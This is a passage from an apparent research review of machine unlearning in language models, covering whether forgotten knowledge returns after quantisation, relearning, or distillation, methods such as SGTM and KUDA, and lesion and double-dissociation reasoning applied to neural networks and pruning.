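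But the share of weights that keep their rounded values doesn't reliably predict whether unlearning survives quantisation. Mishra and Mehreen compared a model before and after GradDiff and found that over 99.9% of the weights had the same rounded value at 4 bits. The share was about 99% at 8 bits, yet unlearning normally survives 8-bit quantisation. They used one grid for the whole model or for each matrix, while practical methods divide the weights into small groups with finer steps. But even with the finer grid in the example above, about 96% of the weights keep their rounded value at 8 bits.

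The size of the update doesn't reliably predict recovery either. RMU changed the weights least of the three methods in the replication, but slightly less knowledge returned with RMU than with GradDiff. Small updates also seem able to survive rounding. Reinforcement learning makes tiny updates too, but Kumar and colleagues found that quantising after it gave better results than simulating quantisation during it, which would be surprising if rounding had erased most of the training.

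#### Forgetting that depends on precise weights

In September 2026, Wang, Deng and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning works only in a narrow region of weight space, and that rounding pushes the model out of it. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, its forgetting deteriorated much faster than its performance on the retain set.

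This could explain the difference between 4 and 8 bits, because rounding error is generally 16 times as large at 4 bits. Even if the update survives on average, as the arithmetic predicts, forgetting could still fail because it depended on precise weights. It is less clear why leaving this region in a random direction should improve the model's retained knowledge.

Two experiments could help distinguish between the explanations. The first would quantise the original model and then add the unlearning update at full precision. If the model forgot again, the loss of the update must have caused the recovery. The second would keep the unlearned model at full precision and add random noise as large as the rounding errors. If the knowledge returned, the forgetting must have been fragile, because nothing would have rounded the update away.

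### Attempts to make unlearning survive

SURE, a method from Zhang and colleagues, raises the learning rate from about 0.00001 to between 0.00005 and 0.0002 and updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. Larger updates are more likely to survive rounding, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that higher learning rates also lead to flatter regions of the loss, so SURE's success fits both explanations.

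Wang and colleagues instead looked for weights with high curvature for the forget set and low curvature for the retain set. During training, they rounded the matrix rows containing these weights, so that the model had to forget despite the rounding. They also updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. The table compares the two repairs on the news articles at 4 bits. The scores without a repair are those Zhang and colleagues published, so they are not independent evidence of the recovery.

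| 4-bit model | Continues the articles | Answers questions about the articles | Answers questions about the retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same, with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same, with Wang and colleagues' repair | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |

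Both repairs prevent most of the recovery, but they also remove some of the knowledge the model was meant to keep. SURE can do more serious damage. When Zhang and colleagues combined it with GradDiff on the novels, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision.

The mathematics behind Wang and colleagues' method suggests why it is hard to avoid such a cost. They treat the errors on the retain and forget sets as parabolas along a line w, with their lowest points a distance d apart:

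retain error = (a/2) w²

forget error = (b/2)(w − d)²

Unlearning minimises the retain error minus λ times the forget error. With a = 2, b = 1, d = 1 and λ = 1, the solution is w = −1, where the forget error is 2, its slope has size 2 and the retain error is 1. Halving b flattens the forget-error curve and cuts the slope to 0.67, so a small disturbance changes the forget error less. But it also lowers the forget error to 0.44, which means much less forgetting. Raising λ to about 2.6 brings the forget error back to 2. The slope is then 1.4, still below the original 2, but the retain error has risen from 1 to 3.3. In this simple model, flattening the forget-error curve makes forgetting more robust, but achieving the same amount of forgetting then damages retained knowledge more.

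Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, adds a penalty whenever an output logit on the forget set differs by less than 0.5 from its value in the original model. They reason that changing the outputs enough requires weight changes that cross rounding boundaries. But thousands of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit, as they do in ordinary unlearning. Lowering an answer's probability from 99% to 1% already changes its logit by about 9 relative to the others.

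Mishra and Mehreen's results on the news articles show no clear benefit from the penalty. At 4 bits, GradDiff alone scored 24.4 for continuing the articles and 49.5 for answering questions about them. With the penalty, scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 for continuing the articles and from 47.4 to 53.1 for answering questions, depending on the settings. The best setting reduced recovery by about two points at most, and it also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 49.0 to 45.6. The setting they highlight had barely forgotten the articles even before quantisation.

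Abitante and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which tolerate higher learning rates, and merged them into the weights before quantising. Their runs without LoRA recovered so little of the unlearned knowledge that the results can't establish that LoRA prevents recovery. LoRA did make the models less sensitive to rounding in other ways. After NPO with training on the retain set, quantising to 4 bits lowered the score for retained knowledge about the novels from 59.7 to 58.1 with LoRA, and from 60.1 to 50.2 with full fine-tuning.

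Some newer unlearning methods seem to resist quantisation better, although they weren't designed to. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after unlearning with its method, quantising the model to 4 bits raised the score on questions about the news articles from 19.4 to 28.8. The score partially recovered, but it stayed below the 36.0 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a retrained model. The corresponding score for the novels fell.

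*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the MLP modules in a few layers to push the activations for unwanted text away from their original values. It also removes most of the part of each update that would affect the retain set. An update ΔW leaves a layer's output for an input x unchanged if x·ΔW = 0. Requiring this exactly for all retained inputs would restrict the updates too much for the model to forget the unwanted text, so the method allows small deviations.

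In Zephyr-7B, KUDA lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 63.8% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Fang and colleagues found that quantising to 4 bits did not consistently restore the unlearned knowledge, although the models lost some of their general ability. KUDA changes activations instead of answers, but that can't be what protects it, since RMU does the same and lost most of its effect at 4 bits in the replication.

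## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone

If compressing an unlearned model brings knowledge back, that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Rounding and pruning may not expose all the knowledge that remains, so researchers also train unlearned models further to see what returns. Because this training can also teach a model new facts, a relearning test has to distinguish newly learned facts from those that were still in the weights.

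### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, randomly split the unlearned facts into two sets, T and V, then retrained the model on T and tested it on V. They chose facts for which knowing one gives almost no help in guessing another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If the retrained model scores higher on V than a model that never knew the facts would after the same retraining, the extra correct answers must come from information left in the weights.

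The test works well when unlearning has given the model a general tendency to avoid such answers. Retraining on T removes this tendency, which also raises accuracy on V because the tendency affected both sets.

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact completely. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed this fact, the final weights would be the same, apart from chance variation in training, as if the right answer had been 1949. In symbols,

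I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on V shows that the weights do not meet this condition, but low accuracy does not prove that they do.

The main experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion weights and three collections of facts from pretraining: dates of historical events, exam questions and hazardous knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. They then retrained it on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others, using this measure:

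recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model on V) / (accuracy of the original model on V)

Both accuracies were measured after retraining on T. For the pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. On the historical dates, retraining restored high accuracy even when RMU was applied much more strongly, reducing accuracy on other material to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 80%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of about 70%, and the model would have regained 83% of the original's advantage over guessing.

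The result was different for randomly generated birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on T, so these two methods may have removed nearly all the information. This fits Chew and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to remove than pretrained knowledge. It also suggests that experiments with invented facts make unlearning look more thorough than it would be in practice.

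Retraining on some of the forgotten facts might fail to restore the others if unlearning hid each fact separately. To test this, Deeb and Roger stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers and changed only the second half during unlearning, while training the model to keep other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining brought it back to 83%. This retraining test is harder to apply to a skill such as programming, because practice on some problems normally helps with others.

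### Six unlearned models compared

A small independent comparison tested six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned by a different method, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model scored 73.2%. The table shows the effect of further training on school mathematics, which contains no biology. ILU is an addition meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

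| Method | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after mathematics training | Change in general knowledge score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | −1.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | +2.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | 54.1% | +29.8 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 35.2% | 40.4% | −6.2 |

The mathematics training almost completely reversed RMU, and less knowledge returned with ILU than without it. GradDiff had damaged the whole model, so the model's higher biology score may be due to a general repair.

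In the same comparison, ablating a direction that separated the unlearned model's activations from the original's restored 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU and 61% for RMU with ILU. Only one model had a clean refusal direction, and ablating that direction restored none of the lost accuracy, so unlearning had not simply taught that model to refuse.

Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate such recovery. In a small sample of questions that the two RMU models answered correctly only after ablation, 40% to 47% of the written answers gave reasoning that supported the chosen option. The share was only 60% to 63% even for questions they answered correctly both before and after ablation. The two NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores are weak evidence of usable knowledge.

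### Shared topic or shared sentence form

How much knowledge returns also depends on the wording of the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied how harmless text can restore forgotten material it doesn't contain. On BLUR, an earlier benchmark, text on the same topic had seemed to work best, but the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so the models trained for different numbers of steps. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset and compared the best scores reached during retraining, most of the advantage of same-topic text disappeared. In a test on the Harry Potter novels, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

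They then separated the effect of the retraining data's topic from that of its sentence form. They made Llama-2-7B-Chat unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU and tested it by asking for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, and the other contained questions asking for the full names of different authors. The table shows how often the forgotten names returned in one comparison.

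| Retraining steps | Same authors, different questions | Different authors, same kind of question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

With only ten authors to forget, each name counts for about ten percentage points. But the contrast is large, and Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern with three unlearning methods.

A model trained without these ten authors never produced their names after either kind of retraining, so the names the unlearned model recovered must still have been in its weights. But the recovery score is a poor measure of how much was there, because changing the form of the retraining questions could move it from 0% to 80%. A low score may only mean that the retraining text had the wrong form. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, T and V had the same multiple-choice format, which may have helped them recover so much.

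The answers in TOFU often begin with a standard phrase such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made these opening words much less likely but affected the names less. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the answers with the right name. Much of the unlearning had therefore blocked access to the stored names without erasing them. Retraining on questions of the same form makes the standard phrase likely again, and the name follows.

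Yoon and colleagues therefore paraphrased the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that they no longer followed one pattern. After 50 unlearning steps, no names returned during retraining. The model also kept more of its knowledge about other authors, with an average score of 0.31 compared with 0.16.

However, the retraining questions were much less similar to the paraphrased forget set (0.22) than to the original one (0.45), so the test had become easier to pass. Retraining on equally varied questions about other authors would be a fairer test. Supplying the opening words no longer produced the names either, which is better evidence because that check involves no retraining.

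In another experiment, the model had learned about Harry Potter in pretraining. After unlearning, retraining it on questions about other fictional worlds restored its answers to ten Harry Potter trivia questions. Retraining it on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though they contained answers to five of the ten. The retrained model sometimes scored higher than it had before unlearning, so some of the gain may have come from practice at answering trivia questions. Training the original model on those questions about other worlds would show how much of the gain came from practice.

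### Reading the weights directly

In a network small enough to interpret completely, researchers can look for the knowledge itself. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical patterns, such as four particular inputs all being on. The weights into each neuron show which patterns it detects. Kodama and colleagues treated each pattern as a concept and removed one in three ways:

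- Gradient ascent trained the network to get the pattern wrong.
- The task-vector method trained a copy to recognise the pattern better, then subtracted that weight update from the original network.
- Distillation trained a student network to imitate the original on data without the pattern.

They then compared, before and after, the weights that had encoded the pattern. A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are at right angles to that direction. The last two columns show how many passes of retraining the network typically needed to recognise at least 80% of the examples again, with a limit of 60.

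| Method | Distance from original weights | Retrained on the removed pattern | Retrained only on other patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 passes | 37 passes, but 54% of runs never recovered |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 passes | 14 passes, but 17% of runs never recovered |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 passes | No run recovered |

Gradient ascent and the task vector stopped the networks from recognising the pattern but left its encoding almost unchanged. The distance is less informative for distillation, because a student that starts from different random weights may use different neurons for the same pattern, which would also give a distance near 1. The student's failure to recover this pattern from the others is stronger evidence that it no longer stored it.

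The distilled networks did not recover the pattern even when Kodama and colleagues retrained them on the full original dataset, from which the original networks had learned it. Slow relearning can therefore mean that a network has become worse at learning, not only that it has lost what it knew. Ellis and Lambon Ralph found a loss of plasticity with a similar effect in networks that learned items in stages.

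Kodama and colleagues also tested whether retraining on other patterns reversed the removal or only changed the weights randomly. They measured what fraction of each weight change lay along the line of the original removal. The fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00, whereas random changes to the weights for a pattern of four inputs would average about 0.42. They conclude that retraining tends to restore the original encoding, much as shared connections restored untrained associations in the small linear networks of Stone and Jupp.

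Random drift can't explain such high fractions, but the later change may not have reversed the removal. All four inputs have the same role in a pattern, so any training may change their weights by similar amounts. The removal and the later change would then lie along nearly the same line even if the later change didn't undo the removal. The fraction is also the same whether the weights move back towards their original values or further away.

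### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

A model may retain knowledge even after it learns to perfectly imitate a model that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained one language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English model on both languages, until the two models' output probabilities were almost the same. As a control, they trained a model with random weights to imitate the English model in the same way.

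All three models now behaved alike, but when Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the fresh student and the English model, which learned at about the same speed. They got the same result with models trained on arithmetic, where the skills to remove were multiplication and division.

This is a problem for retrain equivalence, the usual goal of unlearning, because that goal concerns only a model's predictions. The formerly bilingual model would come close to meeting it, even though its weights still made Korean easy to relearn.

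The result also suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues used an ordinary method to make a model unlearn the unwanted skill, then used that model as a teacher, training a fresh student on its outputs. The student learned the wanted behaviour and was much slower than the teacher to relearn the unwanted skill, in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained without the unwanted data. The student's quality depended on the teacher's. In arithmetic, RMU left a teacher that scored only 62% on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and its student relearned the unwanted skill faster than the students of better teachers.

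Training a fresh student costs a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Each weight w becomes

(1 − α)w + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α controls the amount of damage. This combines the shrinkage and random noise that Stone and Jupp studied separately. At α = 0, the student begins with all the old weights, and at α = 1, it begins with only noise. Distillation then repairs the wanted abilities. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% of the computation of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

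One of the researchers was more pessimistic about unlearning in a later personal account. He suspected that no method could both use little compute and be robust, because the weights that support an unwanted skill also support many others. Robust removal seemed to require enough damage to the old weights, but such damage did not guarantee it, so developers would still have to test whether the model could easily relearn the skill. Ordinary unlearning might be enough where they only need to suppress a behaviour. He based this judgement largely on experiments with small models and acknowledged having no formal argument for why unlearned skills return so easily.

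### Filtering the data or confining what the model learns

A developer who knows before pretraining what a model should not learn can leave it out of the data, but finding it is difficult. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology filter from *Deep Ignorance* (2025) could catch 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The filter removed over 8% of the training data.

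*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced an alternative that keeps the data but controls which weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted topic. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights.
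- Some of the text labelled as harmless runs through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- All other text, including anything the labels missed, can update every weight.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Unwanted text that the labels missed does less harm than it would with filtering, because it mostly updates weights that already specialise in the topic. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish, filtering became much less effective when even a small share of the Spanish stories were unlabelled. SGTM's effectiveness fell more gradually as that share grew, although it made the model somewhat worse at English than filtering did.

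They also trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. To see how much remained, they measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Biology text needed (tokens) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, then RMU | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles filtered out | 92 million |
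| SGTM, then deletion of the reserved weights | 92 million |

Relearning biology after SGTM took 92 million tokens, as much text as learning it after the strictest filtering. That is about two-thirds of Wikipedia's biology text, which is roughly 137 million tokens according to the topic labels. SGTM also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

Filtering and SGTM both require the developer to choose the topic before training. Filtering also needs labels that catch nearly every relevant document, and the developer can add what it leaves out only by further training. SGTM can work with incomplete labels, and the developer can keep the full model and decide later whether to delete the reserved weights. Distillation requires no decision before training, so the developer can still use it when a problem is discovered only in the finished model.

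Shilov and colleagues found that less unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, but the largest model they compared had 64 million weights. It is an open question whether a few reserved heads and neurons per layer could hold everything a much larger model learns about a topic.

### Models that are easier to unlearn

SGTM can also be used to test whether shared structure makes unlearning harmful to other knowledge. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) found that unlearning was harder when a model represented the forget and retain sets similarly. But it compared different forget sets, some of which might have been harder to unlearn for other reasons.

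Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models on the same Wikipedia data, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The more SGTM they used, the more the models' activations for biology differed from those for other topics. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to the models, rather than deleting the reserved weights. These methods used no information about how the models had been trained.

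They compared the damage to other knowledge once the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4, an increase of about 50% in perplexity. With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the most disentangled models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the model trained without SGTM. With a method that pushes the weights away from their original values, the model trained without SGTM suffered about 1.3 times as much damage as the most disentangled models, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did little damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference there is small in absolute terms.

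Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It trains a small set of weights to specialise in biology, which could make biology easier to remove even if the separation between activations had no effect of its own. The models also differed in how much of their training came before SGTM began. Less damage to other knowledge does not mean that less biology remained in the weights after unlearning.

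*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. Making them unlearn horses also damaged their pictures of related animals, such as donkeys and zebras, and the damage was greater for concepts more entangled with horses.

Ordinary training may also reduce entanglement if it continues long enough. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs well on new examples only much later, often suddenly. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, applied the same unlearning methods to networks from before and after this change, most of them trained to classify images. In the grokked networks, the gradients for the forget and retain sets overlapped less, so gradient ascent on the forget set should do less damage to performance on the retain set.

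In one test, Liang and Li tried to make a small network forget 15% of the images in two of its ten classes. Afterwards, its accuracy on those images was 25.1% if unlearning had begun before grokking and 3.7% if it had begun after. A network retrained without these images would still recognise many of them from the others in the same classes, so a lower figure is not necessarily better. Random guessing would give 10%, so at 3.7% the network seems more likely to have suppressed the right answer than to have lost the information.

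Liang and Li also report that grokked networks kept 10% to 20% higher accuracy on retained data. But much of this advantage may have existed before unlearning, because in one comparison the grokked network already had 100% accuracy on that data, while the earlier one had 79%.

Grokking doesn't require anyone to decide what to remove, but it made training take five to six times as long. Liang and Li present it as a way to study what makes unlearning easier, not as a practical method. They found that an optimiser designed to find flatter regions of the loss gave some of the same benefits without full grokking.

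## What damage can show about distributed representations

Relearning can show that a network still holds knowledge it no longer displays, but not where the network holds it. To locate it, researchers usually damage one part at a time and reason that if removing part X destroys skill A, then X performs A.

Psychologists have long reasoned this way about brain injuries, often assuming that the mind is a set of separable parts, each with its own task. Martha Farah named this the "locality assumption" in 1994, as Medler and colleagues (2005) recount. In a network with distributed representations, the same reasoning can lead to wrong conclusions even when the experiment is sound.

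### From damage to function

Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. An MLP layer supplies the name, and an attention head moves it to the position where the model writes its answer. Removing the head destroys the answer, although the head only moves the fact and doesn't store it. Testing the model on other facts with the head removed would help show this, because a head that moves many kinds of fact can't be the special store for one of them.

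A component may have a role even if removing it does no harm, because self-repair can hide the loss. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* makes a similar point about brains. Where several structures can support a function, only particular combinations of lesions produce a deficit, so removing one structure at a time would not reveal their role.

Removing X can also break a skill by giving later components inputs that never occurred in training. Zero ablation of a constant input had this effect in the small network described in the first section.

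### Necessary, sufficient and stored

A component is necessary for a skill if the skill fails without it. It is sufficient if the skill works with it when the alternatives are gone. Suppose X and Y are two components of a network that is otherwise intact:

| Role of X and Y | Without X | Without Y | Without both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are necessary | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Either is sufficient | Works | Works | Fails |
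| Only X matters | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Neither matters | Works | Works | Works |

An experiment that removes only X can't distinguish the first row from the third, or the second from the fourth.

Even the full table doesn't show where the network stores a fact. The MLP layer and the attention head in the example are both necessary for "Paris", so both belong in the first row. Copying the head's output from a prompt about Italy into the run about France might change the answer to "Rome". The head's output would be sufficient to determine the answer, even though the head doesn't store the capital of either country.

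Storage concerns what training put into the weights. Deeb and Roger's definition of complete removal suggests testing for it by asking which weights would be different if the fact had been different. If Lyon had been the capital of France, training would have given the MLP layer different weights but could have left the head the same. In a distributed memory, many weights would change slightly. Researchers can try this by training copies of a model on different versions of an invented fact, but they would need several copies for each version to separate the effect of the fact from chance.

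### How one network can produce a double dissociation

If damage harms skill A more than skill B, A may simply be harder. Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place harms A and spares B, while damage in another place does the reverse. One patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Difficulty alone can't explain both results. One possible explanation is that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

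Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined the same pattern in a network with no such modules. He and Tim Shallice had trained it to pronounce 40 words through their meanings. Abstract words had fewer features of meaning than concrete words. Deleting connections from the spelling units mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, whereas deleting connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired its reading of concrete ones.

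All the words used both sets of connections, but words with many features made more use of the clean-up units. A simple calculation shows how this can produce a double dissociation. Suppose the network reads a word correctly if its total support is at least 0.6, and that damage removes 70% of the support from one source:

| Word | Direct support | Clean-up support | Total after direct damage | Total after clean-up damage |
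| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Abstract | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Each kind of damage pushes only one of the words below 0.6, although both words depend on both sources.

Plaut also found that random lesions of the same size, at the same site, could have quite different effects, and he warned against relying on single patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and one mechanism. These were the extremes of a bell curve of lesion effects, so anyone who tests enough lesions can pick two that seem to show separate functions.

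Data from real patients show the same danger. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 people with damage to one tract of nerve fibres. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words had a correlation of 0.73. Yet one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated all the words. Someone who saw only these two patients would probably conclude that the skills were independent.

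### Which patterns still favour separate parts

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, argues that the dispute over Plaut's result is largely about the word "module". The two sites in Plaut's network contributed differently to the two kinds of word, so they were specialised to some degree. Bullinaria and Nick Chater had found only single dissociations in large enough networks without such sites. Items that followed a common rule survived more damage than exceptions did.

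Network size matters because a single unit in a small network can act almost like a separate module. Bullinaria compared individual inputs to an output unit with that unit's total input. With 30 hidden units, many individual inputs were larger than the total because others cancelled them, so losing one could flip an answer in either direction. With 100 hidden units, very few exceeded the total. He estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to prevent single units from having such large effects.

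A difference in severity can also look like a double dissociation. Suppose a network scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2 after mild damage, but 20% and 40% after severe damage. It does better on task 1 in the first case and on task 2 in the second, but both tasks may depend on one shared resource and decline at different rates. The severely damaged network is worse at both tasks. Two networks would give stronger evidence if each did better than the other on one task, as CAV and PW did, because a difference in the amount of one resource can't produce that pattern by itself.

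Even this pattern is not conclusive, because Bullinaria produced it in a fully distributed network. He made exceptions about 30 times as frequent as regular items, then compared particular amounts of damage to hidden units and to connections. High frequency protected the exceptions, and following a rule protected the regular items, but the two kinds of protection failed at different rates.

A double dissociation is therefore the strongest evidence for separate parts when it appears in a large network, holds on average over many lesions and at several lesion strengths, and uses items matched for frequency and difficulty. Chater points out that a single dissociation can still count against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it.

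In Bullinaria's simulations, the items that the networks learned first usually ended up furthest from the threshold for an error and were the last to fail under damage. However, all the items were in the training data from the start, so the networks learned the easier or more frequent ones first. The result doesn't show whether a skill resists damage better when a developer introduces it earlier than an equally difficult one.

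### Why removing one unit can harm several features

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two units like this:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, a later component multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row and adds the results. If only one feature is present, it scores 1 and the other two each score −0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 identifies the right one.

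The next table gives each feature's own score after damage:

| Damage | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 removed | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unit 2 removed | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Removing unit 1 destroys A and weakens B and C. Removing unit 2 spares A but makes B and C indistinguishable, because each now gives 0.25 on both checks. With the threshold at 0.5, these results look like a double dissociation between A and B, yet unit 1 helps represent all three features. In a large network that spreads each feature over thousands of units, removing one unit would usually harm each feature only slightly.

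Ablating a feature's direction instead of a unit doesn't completely avoid the problem. If the ablated direction is r and another feature has direction f, both of length 1, that feature's score falls from 1 to

1 − (f·r)²

For A and B, f·r is −0.5, so ablating A's direction leaves B's score at 0.75. If the overlap were 0.1, B would keep 99% of its score.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are not proof of superposition. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a network's design may not favour aligning features with individual neurons. The network could then spread features over several neurons even if it had enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

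### Pruning that cuts or reverses a circuit

Damage can also leave a mechanism in place but make it produce the wrong answer. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned GPT-2 small and tested it on the name task, in which "John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that work together on this task. Faumi and Sumanathilaka made twelve pruned models by removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, chosen by weight size or at random, and did not retrain any of them.

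The table shows some of the results for 300 sentences. The third column is the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The fourth compares the direct contribution of the retrieval heads, which copy the right name, with their contribution in the intact model.

| Deleted components | Right name preferred | Logit difference | Retrieval heads' contribution | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
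| None | 94.8% | 2.94 | 100% | 11.5 |
| 50% of heads, by size | 45.7% | −0.20 | 0% | 41.2 |
| 70% of heads, by size | 47.9% | −0.11 | 0% | 83.8 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | −8.9% | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 17.7% | −2.48 | −30.8% | 74.6 |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 42.2% | −0.69 | −4.4% | 18,934 |

Deleting half or more of the heads by size removed the retrieval heads, and the model then chose between the names at roughly chance level. Faumi and Sumanathilaka call this "circuit zeroing". Deleting 30% of the neurons by size instead caused "circuit inversion". All 26 heads remained and could still copy, but they copied the wrong name, "John". One retrieval head now gave 65% of its attention to "John" and only 5% to the right name.

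A model can therefore still give correct answers after losing the mechanism that used to produce them. But guessing between two names gives 50% accuracy, so the 46% to 48% that remained after zeroing is not evidence of a working substitute. The zeroed models favoured the wrong name slightly more often than the right one, which contradicts Faumi and Sumanathilaka's suggestion that the rest of the model favours the right name in most sentences. Accuracy also fell sharply in both cases, so it did not hide the damage, contrary to their claim. Their argument against perplexity is stronger. The inverted model had lower perplexity than the model that lost 30% of its heads at random, but was much worse at the task.

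Inversion also shows that deleting part of a network can mislead researchers about what that part does. Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that the neurons supply information the heads need to find the right name, but someone who deleted the neurons and saw the model choose the wrong name might conclude that the neurons make the choice. They also used a tool that reconstructs the intact model's activations. After the deletion, its error in an early layer rose from 0.44 to 156, so later components received highly abnormal inputs.

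More damage made the inversion weaker. The logit difference went from −2.48 at 30% sparsity to −1.32 at 50% and −0.69 at 70%, as the model lost the ability to tell the names apart. Testing only at 70% would not have shown how strongly lighter damage reversed the preference.

A second task, completing a range of years with a later year, depends mainly on MLP layers. Deleting 30% of the neurons by size reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 0.2%, while deleting 30% of the heads by size reduced it to 66.1%. Deleting neurons did more damage than deleting heads on both tasks, so the two tasks do not form a double dissociation.

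All these results come from one small model and one random seed. Faumi and Sumanathilaka's account of inversion is also contradictory. They describe deleting the neurons with the smallest weights but attribute the damage to the loss of the largest weights.

### Skills that don't line up with neurons

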